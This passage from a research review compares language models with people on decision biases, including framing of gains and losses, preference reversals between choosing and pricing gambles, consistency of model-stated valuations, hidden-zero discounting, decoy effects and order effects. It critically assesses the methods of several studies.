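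Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of model to training in mathematical reasoning. Their best evidence comes from comparing closely related open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves like the conversational models, while its mathematical counterpart behaves like the reasoning models. The conversational and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo 3 differ in the same way. Ge and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 at intermediate points in its training. Its two versions already differed after the first stage of tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the later stages had no systematic effect on the difference.

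The conversational Olmo 3 complicates this account. Its developers started from the reasoning version as it stood after that first stage, so it had been through the mathematical training, yet it still ended up among the conversational models. Its later tuning may have undone the effect, or the effect may depend on working through the problem before answering, and not just on having learned how to.

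### Larger and newer models

Bini and colleagues found that models answered questions about preferences more like people as they improved, which seems at first to contradict this picture. They put 16 classic questions to 12 models from four companies. Of the six questions about preferences, Claude 2 mostly answered as people do on one, the newer Claude 3 Haiku on three, the larger Claude 3 Opus on four, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on five. On the ten questions about beliefs, which include judging probabilities, the trend reversed, and larger and newer models gave the correct answer more often.

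On the preference questions, larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers than smaller ones of the same generation, but the rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. Only one of the six preference questions, the one about the $1,000 and $2,000 bonuses, directly tests gain-loss framing. The other five test loss aversion, the weighting of probabilities, narrow framing (judging a decision in isolation), a dislike of unknown odds, and impatience, so a model could become more human-like on one of these, such as impatience, without becoming more sensitive to wording.

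The two experiments also used different models. Bini and colleagues tested non-reasoning models released between 2022 and 2024, and "newer" in their study means GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5. Ge and colleagues compared models from 2025, some of which reason at length before they answer. Models may have become more human-like for a few years, and reasoning models may then have ended that trend.

The form of answer each study asked for could also explain some of the disagreement. Bini and colleagues asked for a choice, a confidence level, an explanation of under 50 words and a label saying whether the reasoning was intuitive or analytical. Ge and colleagues asked for a letter, sometimes with an explanation. In their study, asking for a one-sentence justification moved most models towards the payoff maximiser. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved conversational models part of the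 way back, perhaps because it made them wordier but no better at mathematics.

The most important difference is that one option in each pair Ge and colleagues used has a higher average payoff, so a model can choose by multiplying amounts by probabilities. In the bonus question, both options have the same average payoff, so the chooser has to decide on some other basis. (Bini and colleagues count taking the sure option both times as the rational answer, but gambling both times would also be consistent with expected utility theory.) The options in the disease problem tie in the same way. The reasoning models' good results therefore show that they do the multiplication, but not how they would choose when the options tie.

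### Reasoning models when the options tie

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested five systems on choices between options with the same average payoff. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning step, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gain version of every scenario offered half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points, each worth half a point on average. The loss versions offered the same chances of preventing a loss, or of securing territory or trade routes under threat.

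Payne ran three civilian and four geopolitical scenarios, 25 times per model and version. Treating the certain option as the safe one gives these framing gaps for the five models together:

| Scenario | Safe choices, gain version | Safe choices, loss version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | 81 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | 42 |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% | 30 |
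| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | −3 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | −6 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −46 |

Reasoning did not consistently protect models against framing effects. In the championship game, o3 moved towards risk almost as far as GPT-4o did, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much the same with and without its reasoning step. In the military scenarios, o3 correctly worked out about 85% of the time that the options tied, yet it still took more risk in the loss versions of the maritime crisis and the border dispute. This is consistent with the model using the story to choose between options it has found to be tied.

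Payne's figures don't support his conclusion that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The largest gap is in a sports match scenario, and the second largest is in a career change scenario, where the effect runs in the opposite direction to that in people. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, is about 43 points in the civilian scenarios and 23 in the geopolitical ones. The geopolitical scenarios are more consistent in direction, with three of the four showing an effect in the same direction as in people.

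These gaps also measure more than wording. The gain version of the championship game has the score level with two minutes left, while the loss version has the coach's team 15 points behind. A coach who takes more risks when far behind isn't being inconsistent. The maritime crisis and the border dispute come closer to changing only the wording, because the situation and the three courses of action stay largely the same. Even there, the loss version adds a warning that inaction could mean losing the territory permanently, which is a reason to act more forcefully.

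When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, the effect disappeared. He tested this version only on GPT-4o and o3, and both reported indifference between the options in nearly every run. When forced to choose, they always took the certain option, in both the gain and loss versions. Payne infers that the bias comes with the language of the stories. That may be right, but in the quoted answers from o3, an outcome's value is assumed to be proportional to its size. Under that assumption, shifting the reference point cannot change the ranking, so replacing the stories with notation may also have made a framing effect impossible.

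Indifference may also explain some of the gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand measured. They required an answer of A or B, so models could not report a tie, and those with little preference between the options may have chosen based on the wording. They also describe a 2026 study of high-stakes advice in which Zhang and colleagues stated the same probability as a gain or a loss. The recommendation changed in about a third of cases, but mostly to or from an uncertain answer and seldom to the opposite recommendation.

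The newest systems in these experiments are GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from late 2025. Chandramouli and Gernand collected their data in November 2026 but used models from 2024 and 2025. It remains unclear how later reasoning models respond when ordinary sentences describe the same tied options as gains and as losses.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Chandramouli and Gernand also measured how the gap changed when the models could read up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. Each card compared the two options on one point, such as cost, timing or the worst case. The framing gaps, in percentage points, were:

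| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Every gap shrank when models went from no cards to two. Part of that drop may come from the format, since models without cards answered at once, while models with cards first had to choose which to read. From two cards to four, the format stayed the same, and the gap shrank in four models and grew in two. In GPT-4o-mini, it grew by 30 points and ended up larger than it had been with no cards. Only two of the 18 gaps with cards, GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two, met Chandramouli and Gernand's strict test for being under 10 points.

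The cards favoured the safe option, so the smaller gaps don't show that the models were less sensitive to wording. In the outbreak scenario, for instance, according to the cards, the risky programme takes effect about two weeks later, has unknown side effects at full scale and exposes the whole population to the gamble. Only the card on benefits favours the risky option. The models mostly opened the cards on reliability and the worst case, which emphasise the gamble's uncertainty and downside.

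Under gain wording, most models already chose the safe option nearly every time, so reasons for caution could hardly raise that share, but they could raise it much more under loss wording. GPT-4.1 stayed at 100% safe choices under gain wording, while its share under loss wording rose from 38% to 96%. A general push towards caution would narrow the gap in this way even if the model remained just as responsive to the frame. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 27 points with no cards to 7 with four, but the estimated effect of loss wording on the odds of a safe choice was about the same.

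The gap might also shrink because the card on benefits describes what each option saves and the card on the worst case describes what it loses, so a model that opens both reads about the outcomes in both wordings. In people, complete descriptions often weaken the framing effect, so this would be a human-like response. To separate it from the push towards caution, an experimenter would need cards that favour neither option.

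For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from one text, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs on that text and GPT-4o in 66%, but both chose it in at least 96% of runs on the other texts. The outbreak text closely resembles the disease problem, so the models may be responding to a familiar pattern or to the mention of deaths. The two versions may also differ in meaning. The introduction says that the outbreak will "affect" 600 people, not that it will kill them, so "200 people are saved" does not strictly imply that the other 400 die.

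The student results are little help in judging whether the models respond to the cards as people do. The difference between the gain and loss scenarios was 19 points among students who opened no card or one card, −4 among those who opened two or three, and 6 among those who opened four. The last two figures have wide margins of error. But the students chose how much to read, and those who read little may have been less interested or more tired. The drop is also statistically significant in only one of two standard analyses.

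Ge and colleagues also sometimes replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They call the resulting change in behaviour the description-history gap. When shown histories, every widely used model answered less like a payoff maximiser and more like people. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models also changed a great deal, so reasoning models in general are not as stable as the leading ones.

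People moved in the opposite direction, choosing in ways that came closer to maximising the average payoff when they saw histories. The models' answers resembled people's more closely in this condition, but the change of format had opposite effects on how rational the two groups' choices were. This is fairly direct evidence that models and people respond differently to a change in conditions, even when their answers are similar.

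However, the histories contain slightly different information from the descriptions. If an option has a 10% chance of paying 7, about one in eight lists of 20 draws will show no wins. Someone who averages the numbers in such a list could sensibly reject an option that looked better in the description. Many models became more rational with 100 draws than with 20, as one would expect if sampling luck or the difficulty of reading the lists affects their choices.

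Bini and colleagues tried to make the models more consistent. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4%. Giving it a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce the bias. On three questions about prospect theory, they also gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%, so the summary seems to have led the models to imitate human errors more than avoid them. By contrast, people who recognise the disease problem show a somewhat smaller framing effect, though recognising a question is different from reading a summary of the research.

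## Do models choose one gamble and put a higher price on the other?

To test for preference reversals, experimenters ask people to choose between two options and later to put a price on each. People often choose one option but put a higher price on the other, and so do recent language models. The finding in humans dates from 1971, and researchers have tried hard to explain it away without success. The most direct evidence on models comes from two 2026 studies and is harder to interpret.

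### Choosing and pricing in people

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of gambles like this one:

- the safer gamble: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- the long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Each gamble is worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the gambles in such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each gamble and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safer gamble about half the time, but 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had done so. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot and pricing the safer gamble higher, was rare, and 83% of the students never showed it.

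The students were not indifferent between the gambles. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and when they chose the safer gamble, their ratings averaged about 3.1 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

Careless answering is a more serious alternative explanation. Suppose each student has one true ranking of the two gambles and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Let p be the probability that the true ranking favours the safer gamble. The frequencies of the four combinations of choice and price then determine p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25. Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. The error model comes closest to these values at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all answers.

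Nearly all the pricing error was in the long shots. On average, the students asked $3.56 more than the average payoff for a long shot, but only 7 cents less than the average payoff for a safer gamble. When a second group named the most they would pay to play each gamble, the overpricing disappeared on average. Reversals in the usual direction became less common but still outnumbered those in the opposite direction.

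In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money under a procedure that rewards honest pricing. After a student named a selling price for a gamble, a roulette wheel generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the experimenter bought the gamble for the offered amount. Otherwise, the student played it. A student who asked too much would miss offers worth taking, and one who asked too little would have to accept offers that were too low.

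Reversals still occurred. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had three times chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He had priced the first gamble at 400 points every time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. A trader can exploit someone who stands by such answers, using a "money pump". The person buys the second gamble for 550 points, swaps it for the first because he prefers it, and sells that for 400. He is left with neither gamble and 150 fewer points, and the trader can repeat the process. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change any.

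Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972, published 1973) then took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Forty-four people, including seven professional dealers, played 53 complete games with their own money. When they chose the safer of two attractive gambles, they priced the long shot higher in 185 of 229 cases (81%), but when they chose the long shot, they priced the safer gamble higher in only 25 of 255 cases (10%).

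The casino players were also given gambles that lose money on average, and for these the pattern reversed. When players chose a small chance of a large loss over a large chance of a small one, they usually offered more to get rid of the gamble they had chosen than the one they had rejected. This rules out two simple explanations of the original result, that people ask high prices in the hope of a bargain or that they would rather play than sell. Either would have raised the prices of these gambles too, but the players set them too low.

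Economists were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) said they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals persisted through all their changes of method. Collins and James (2015) point out that Cox and Grether (1996) made them less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals ran about equally in both directions, as random error would produce. Experience can therefore weaken the effect, but monetary incentives alone don't remove it.

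### Why asking for a price favours the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who price an attractive gamble start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. One student defended his price for a gamble with a 7 in 36 chance of winning by saying it was less than half the prize. He explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing between the gambles but not when setting the price. People choosing between two gambles have no such starting point, because they can compare the odds and prizes directly.

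The second experiment supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safer gamble's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize was almost uncorrelated with which gamble they chose (−0.03). Differences in the possible losses influenced choices but not prices.

Under the general principle that psychologists call scale compatibility, a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A prize in dollars translates directly into a price in dollars, while a probability has to be converted first. The payoff therefore counts for more in setting a price than in making a choice.

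Reversals could also occur without violating procedure invariance (the requirement that choosing and pricing give the same ranking) if people's preferences are circular. The student who priced the long shot at 550 and the safer gamble at 400 might prefer the long shot to 475 points for certain, 475 points to the safer gamble, and the safer gamble to the long shot. His prices would then accurately reflect inconsistent preferences. Offering him a choice between the long shot and 475 points for certain tests this explanation. If he takes the points, he priced the long shot too high. Using comparisons of this kind, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* that circular preferences cannot adequately explain the reversals, and that the main cause is the overpricing of long shots.

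They also found reversals between payments at different dates, which scale compatibility explains in the same way. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) describes newer experiments with both kinds of option. In direct choices, people favoured the less risky gamble and the earlier payment, but on average they put higher values on the riskier gamble and the later payment. The paper traces these reversals to the difficulty of comparing options when each is better in one respect, rather than to scale compatibility.

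### Four models and 28 pairs of gambles

The closest equivalent of the 1971 experiment for language models is a preregistered study that its author posted on an online forum in May 2026. The author calls the accompanying paper a work in progress, so the results are provisional. The study tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The models saw 28 pairs made up of a safer gamble and a long shot of similar average value, and another eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better.

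For every pair of gambles, the author asked three questions in separate requests: which gamble the model preferred, what it would sell the first for, and what it would sell the second for. The author repeated each question ten times, in three formats, for a total of 25,920 calls. The order of the gambles was exactly balanced, so a position effect can't explain the results.

Because the answers come from separate requests, no price belongs to any particular choice, and the author had to work with shares. Let c be the share of runs in which the model chooses the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble gets the higher price, with ties counted as half. If a choice and a price comparison are drawn at random, the probability that they disagree is

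c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term measures the human pattern of choosing the safer gamble but pricing the long shot higher, and the second measures the reverse. Suppose the model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of runs and prices it higher in 30% of comparisons, lower in 60% and the same in 10%. Then c is 0.8, v is 0.35 because ties count as half, and the inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

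Some of that might be an accident of the random matching. But out of 100 choices, 80 favour the safer gamble, and at most 35 of those can be matched with a price comparison that agrees, so at least 45 must disagree however they are matched. In general, the inconsistency can't be less than |c − v|, which is 0.45 here.

In the main format, the models' average inconsistency was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Inconsistency was low for pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, so the models weren't simply failing to compare gambles. The table compares these figures with the human ones, as percentages of all answers. The last column is the second column minus the third.

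| Who answered | Chose safer, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer higher | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, selling prices, imaginary stakes | 42.5 | 3.1 | 45.6 | 39.4 |
| Students, buying prices, imaginary stakes | 27.1 | 12.7 | 39.8 | 14.4 |
| Students, selling prices, real stakes | 32.1 | 4.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Casino players, attractive gambles | 38.2 | 5.2 | 43.4 | 33.1 |
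| Four models, lowest reasoning settings | 38.9 | 9.5 | 48.4 | 29.4 |
| Four models, highest reasoning settings | 25.4 | 5.3 | 30.7 | 20.1 |

The totals for people and models are not strictly comparable, because only people's choices and prices come in real pairs. Applying the models' formula to the first group of students as a whole would give 51% instead of the actual 46%. The last column avoids this problem because it equals the average of c minus the average of v, which doesn't depend on which choice goes with which price. On that measure, the models fall within the human range at both settings. But the gambles were different, and the human figure varies from 14 to 39 points depending on the gambles and the pricing method, so the results support only a similarity in direction and rough size.

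More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models, most in Anthropic's and least in OpenAI's, but it seems to have removed mainly random variation. The smallest inconsistency compatible with the models' shares, the average of |c − v|, fell only from 34.2% to 27.1%. The rest, which is zero when a model answers at least one of the two questions the same way every time, fell from 14.2% to 3.6%.

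### How many of these are real reversals?

A model can have a positive value of |c − v| without having two conflicting rankings. If it ranks the safer gamble first but reports prices more erratically than choices, it might choose that gamble in 90% of runs and price it higher in 60%. The minimum inconsistency is then 0.3, even though both questions indicate the same ranking. In the worked case, 0.8 and 0.35 are on opposite sides of one half, which is stronger evidence of conflicting rankings. With only ten runs per question, chance also inflates |c − v|. If both true shares were 0.5 and the price share were known exactly, the measured choice share would still differ from it by about 0.12 on average. Chance less easily explains why reversals in one direction outnumber those in the other by about four or five to one.

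Ties are a bigger worry. A model might work out the average payoff of two gambles, price both at $4, and take the safer one because it has to choose. That isn't inconsistent, but c is 1 and v is 0.5, so the model scores 50%, all in the human direction. The author treated prices within 25 cents of each other as tied, which makes ties more likely. GPT-4o and o3 chose in much this way when Payne gave them tied options in mathematical notation. Ties can hardly account for everything, since the author reports that the models frequently priced the long shot higher. Still, overpricing in dollars, which was clear among the students, would be better evidence than a score that counts half of every tie.

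Finally, a model could produce these figures even if each run followed a coherent set of values. In the earlier example, three people chose between a book and a concert ticket. Two would pay $1 more for the book, and the third would pay $25 more for the ticket. If a model answers like the first two in two thirds of its runs and like the third in the rest, it chooses the book 67% of the time. But when the prices come from separate requests, the book's price is higher only if both requests happen to follow the first pattern, which is 44% of the time. The formula then gives a minimum inconsistency of 22%.

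The author acknowledges this possibility and proposes asking for the choice and both prices within one session, in varying order. That would be closer to the human experiments, in which one person gave all the answers and could remember the earlier ones. It would also introduce a new factor, because a model with its earlier choice in context may adjust its prices to fit.

### One set of values for flights, apartments and hotels

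In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of asking for an amount of money, without using any choices. They did this because some software asks a language model how much a user would pay for various things, then treats the answers as coming from a single utility function, which gives each item one value. They tested whether any such function could reproduce the answers of six models.

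Each request began with a statement from an imaginary user, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." In one type of question, the model had to state the most that the user would pay for a single item. In the other, it was given two offers with listed prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so any inconsistency in those estimates isn't direct evidence about the models' own preferences.

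Ford and colleagues connect the two types of question by assuming that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. Suppose a model's answers put the user's maximum price at $300 for one flight and $420 for another, and the flights cost $220 and $360. The first leaves the user $80 better off and the second $60. The second flight would have to be $20 cheaper to match the first, so a consistent model will answer −$20 when asked to compare them.

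The overall test works in three steps:

1. Average the model's 15 answers to each question.
2. Give every item whatever value makes the whole list fit those averages best, and measure the typical error that remains (the square root of the average squared difference).
3. Simulate many sets of answers that do follow the fitted values, with as much random variation as the model showed. Refit the values each time and count how often the remaining error is as large as the real one.

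The values don't have to follow any formula, so a bad fit can't be due to a poor theory of what makes a flight attractive. Ford and colleagues ran the test separately for nine combinations of product and user. Five of the six models failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. For GPT-5.5, the remaining error averaged $14.60 for flights (about 4% of the listed price), $51.70 for apartments (about 2%) and $105.70 for hotels (about 19%).

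Two narrower checks help locate the problem. The path check compares a model's direct comparison of two offers with the sum of its answers through intermediate offers. If a model says that flight B is worth $20 less than flight A, and flight C $30 less than flight B, it should say that C is worth $50 less than A. The second check compares the answer for a pair of offers with the answers for the two single items, as in the example above. A comparison fails if the difference is larger than chance would explain. It counts as a reversal only if the two estimates favour different offers, each by more than its margin of error.

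| Model | Path check: failures of 96 | Path check: reversals | Pair against single items: failures of 48 | Pair against single items: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 | 4 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 1 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 0 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 2 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

GPT-5.5's amounts disagreed in 40 of the 48 comparisons between pairs and single items, but only one disagreement changed which offer ranked higher. The gamble study, which also tested GPT-5.5, found frequent contradictions, but it compared choices with prices. Scale compatibility predicts a conflict there because only the price is in dollars. Both of Ford and colleagues' questions require answers in dollars, so the listed prices should strongly influence both answers.

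Their offers also differed more in value than the gambles in most human and model experiments, which are so nearly tied that a small shift is enough to reverse the order. The hotel rooms had half a star, 2.8 stars or five stars and cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. Between some of those offers, a model can misjudge the value by $100 and still favour the same room. The strict definition of a reversal, which requires both estimates to be clearly different from zero, further lowers the number of reversals counted.

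Some of the failures may not be inconsistencies. The assumption that an offer is worth its value minus its price excludes fixed budgets. Someone who can't spend more than $2,500 a month on rent might pay at most $2,500 for either a good apartment or a better one. If both were offered at $1,800, the same person could sensibly pay another $300 for the better one. The single-item answers imply no difference in value and the comparison implies a difference of $300, but they don't contradict each other. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes binding budgets, and one of their imaginary tenants explicitly wants to stay within a reasonable budget. This objection applies less to the path check because it uses only comparisons between offers, and most models failed that check less often.

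Wording may also contribute, because Ford and colleagues used only one phrasing for each type of question. A model that is very sensitive to small changes in phrasing could fail the second check for that reason alone. Their practical point still holds, since software that treats the two types of answer as interchangeable will go wrong whatever the cause. But the cause matters when comparing models with people, whose stated prices also vary with the wording of the question.

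Neither study put its questions to people, and in both, the model received each question in a separate request. Ford and colleagues suggest giving people the same questions to check whether their answers fit a single list of values more closely than the models' answers do, and whether people and models fail on the same comparisons. For the gambles, a matched test would need to use the same 28 pairs and have each person both choose and set prices, with each model doing both in one session.

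## Do models match people on other wording, on added options and on order?

Language models usually shift in the same direction as people when someone adds a clause to a statement, mentions that a payment will be followed by nothing, or offers a third option. They differ most from people in how they react to details that have little to do with the options, such as which option comes first or whether agreeing means answering "yes" or "no". Few of these experiments gave people and models the same items, so most of the similarities reach only the lowest of the four grades, a shift in the same direction.

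### Statements with an added clause

Lior and colleagues gave people and models the same items. Their dataset, WildFrame, contains 500 positive and 500 negative statements from Amazon reviews, to which GPT-4 added a clause of the opposite sentiment. Five people and eleven models judged whether each result was positive or negative overall. A judgement counted as a shift if it matched the sentiment of the added clause.

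People shifted more often when a positive clause softened a negative statement than when a negative clause weakened a positive one. All the models except GPT-4o showed the same asymmetry, but the sentences themselves may have caused it. If GPT-4 wrote stronger positive clauses than negative ones, any competent reader would respond this way.

Matching people's shifts statement by statement is a harder test. The correlation between the model's shifts and people's was 0.52 for GPT-3.5, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the lowest correlations of the eleven models, and GPT-5-mini did about as well as several small open models. Larger models matched people better in the Llama and Mistral families but worse in the Gemma family. Noise from having only five human judges per statement lowers all these correlations.

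Some of the disagreement is systematic. Lior and colleagues looked at statements on which all five people agreed but GPT-5-mini gave the opposite answer. People judged "I love it! But it's too expensive" positive despite the complaint, while the model judged it negative. When a statement about something grave, such as childhood abuse, ended with a remark about resilience, people often judged it positive and the model judged it negative.

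WildFrame's clauses add information, so none of these shifts violates description invariance. The models' answers suggest that the information matters more than the phrasing. Over 70% of the positive and negative labels stayed the same when Lior and colleagues paraphrased the same facts, but about 55% changed when they added a different fact to the same statement.

*Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models* (Flusberg and Holmes, 2024) adapted a range of human experiments on word choice, metaphor and grammar, and found that some but not all of the effects replicated in models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether cues about pleasure or usefulness affect how often models pick a premium product. Every model picked it more often with the pleasure cues, as people tend to. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248%, but paying with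 a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by only 36%. Similar changes in the source of money have substantial effects on people. The models therefore match people in the direction of these effects, but probably not in which cues matter most.

### Sooner or later

*Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) illustrates the hidden-zero effect with someone who is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If the first offer reads "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", the person prefers to wait for the £120. The payments haven't changed, so this is a framing effect in the strict sense. Spelling out the zero in the other offer ("£0 today and £120 in 25 weeks") makes no difference.

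The effect is small in people. In *Stuck in Time*, a study of how a loss of income affects patience, stating the zero lowered people's discount rates (how quickly a reward loses value with delay) for both gains and losses, but it accounted for only 1.2% to 2.4% of the variation in those rates.

Researchers often group two other effects with this one. In the magnitude effect, people become more patient when all the amounts are larger. In the sign effect, they discount future gains more steeply than future losses. Both effects come from changes in the outcomes themselves, so a person can show them without being inconsistent. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* makes the same distinction and uses "framing" only for the hidden zero.

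The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports all three effects in language models. It also reports two differences from people. The models show no decimal effect, which in people is a tendency to be more patient when amounts have odd cents, such as $25.12, than when they are round. The other difference is in how value falls with delay. For a reward of size A after t weeks, the two standard formulas are

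- exponential: A × dᵗ, where d is a number just below 1
- hyperbolic: A / (1 + kt), where k measures impatience

Someone who discounts hyperbolically can change their preference when both payments are delayed by the same amount. With k at 0.01 per week, £120 in 25 weeks is worth 120/1.25 = £96, so £100 today is better. If both payments move 50 weeks later, the £100 is worth 100/1.5 ≈ £67 and the £120 is worth 120/1.75 ≈ £69, so the £120 is better. Under exponential discounting, the ranking can't change because the extra 50 weeks multiply both values by the same number. The preprint finds that people discount hyperbolically and models exponentially, so the models are more consistent.

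The preprint argues that the models therefore aren't simply repeating published findings, since they would then also show the two missing effects. This argument is fair for hyperbolic discounting, which textbooks describe at length, but weaker for the decimal effect, because far fewer texts mention it.

Some models have no discount curve to classify. A chooser should pick the later reward more often as the extra payment grows or the wait gets shorter. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several reasoning versions, did not follow this pattern. Some were small, such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, so the result may not apply to larger ones. But a hidden-zero effect means little in a model whose choices don't depend sensibly on the amount and the delay. People react to the zero in only one of the two offers, so a good further test would be whether models do the same. A model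 that merely reacted to the mention of a zero would react to it in either offer.

### Adding a third option

People sometimes change which of two phones they prefer when the shop also stocks a third, which a consistent chooser wouldn't do. Suppose phone A costs $200 and has a 10-hour battery, phone B costs $320 and has a 16-hour battery, and half of the customers choose each. The table uses invented shares to show four effects of adding a third phone.

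| Phone added | Effect | A | B | Added phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $340, 15 hours | Attraction: B looks better beside a phone it beats on both counts | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| $340, 15 hours | Repulsion: the poor phone makes the similar phone B look worse | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| $440, 22 hours | Compromise: B gains on A because it is now in the middle | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| $330, 16.5 hours | Similarity: the new phone takes customers from B | 50% | 25% | 25% |

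The similarity effect can occur even when everyone is consistent, because half of B's customers like the new phone slightly better and everybody else keeps their choice. The attraction effect requires some inconsistency, because B's share rises when the new phone is added. Customers with fixed rankings could leave B for the new phone, but those who ranked A above B would have no reason to switch to B. The same reasoning applies to a model that follows a different fixed ranking on each run.

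Psychologists demonstrated the attraction effect in 1982 by comparing choices between two brands with choices among the same two and a decoy. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted that experiment for language models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) replaced the brands with job candidates in six occupations and found the effect consistently in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The effect was larger on average in GPT-4, the more capable model. The models' choices also depended strongly on the candidates' order or labels. Even without a decoy, the models sometimes chose one candidate much more often than the other, although the two were meant to be equally attractive.

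Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested all four effects in several GPT models. They asked the models for choice probabilities and mapped how the effects depended on the position of the added option. They needed the map because attraction and repulsion are opposites, so a chooser can show both only if different decoys produce them. All four effects appeared consistently, but the models' maps differed in some respects from the human ones. The resemblance therefore goes beyond direction, since the models reproduced four distinct patterns, two of them opposed, but it does not fully extend to how the effects respond to the details of the options.

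### First, last and middle

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), reversing the order of the answers to a question about a movie star's kiss changed GPT's choices much more than such reversals typically change people's. But when asked whether it is permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, the model said no in over 99% of runs in both orders.

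In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) looked for a pattern in these effects. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to pick the strongest job candidate from a set of résumés or the best colour for a child's room. The options within each set were of similar quality, and the sets covered four quality levels.

The models tended to pick the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, but they switched at different quality levels. For colours, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first option only in the best set, GPT-4o-mini in the top two sets and Llama 3 8B in the top three. At temperature 0, every model picked the same position at least 98% of the time at each quality level. When two job candidates had the same gender, the one in the favoured position won about 94% of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, 89% with Llama and 88% with Claude.

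With three options, the models again favoured the first option when all were good. When the options were worse, GPT-4o-mini and Claude sometimes favoured the middle one. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour at one quality level, and Claude did so 83% of the time at another. Llama split its choices evenly between first and last at one level and never chose the middle.

These figures overstate how much position matters in ordinary choices, because Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither option consistently won. They also used different colours for different models, so a "good" colour for Claude may not be one for Llama.

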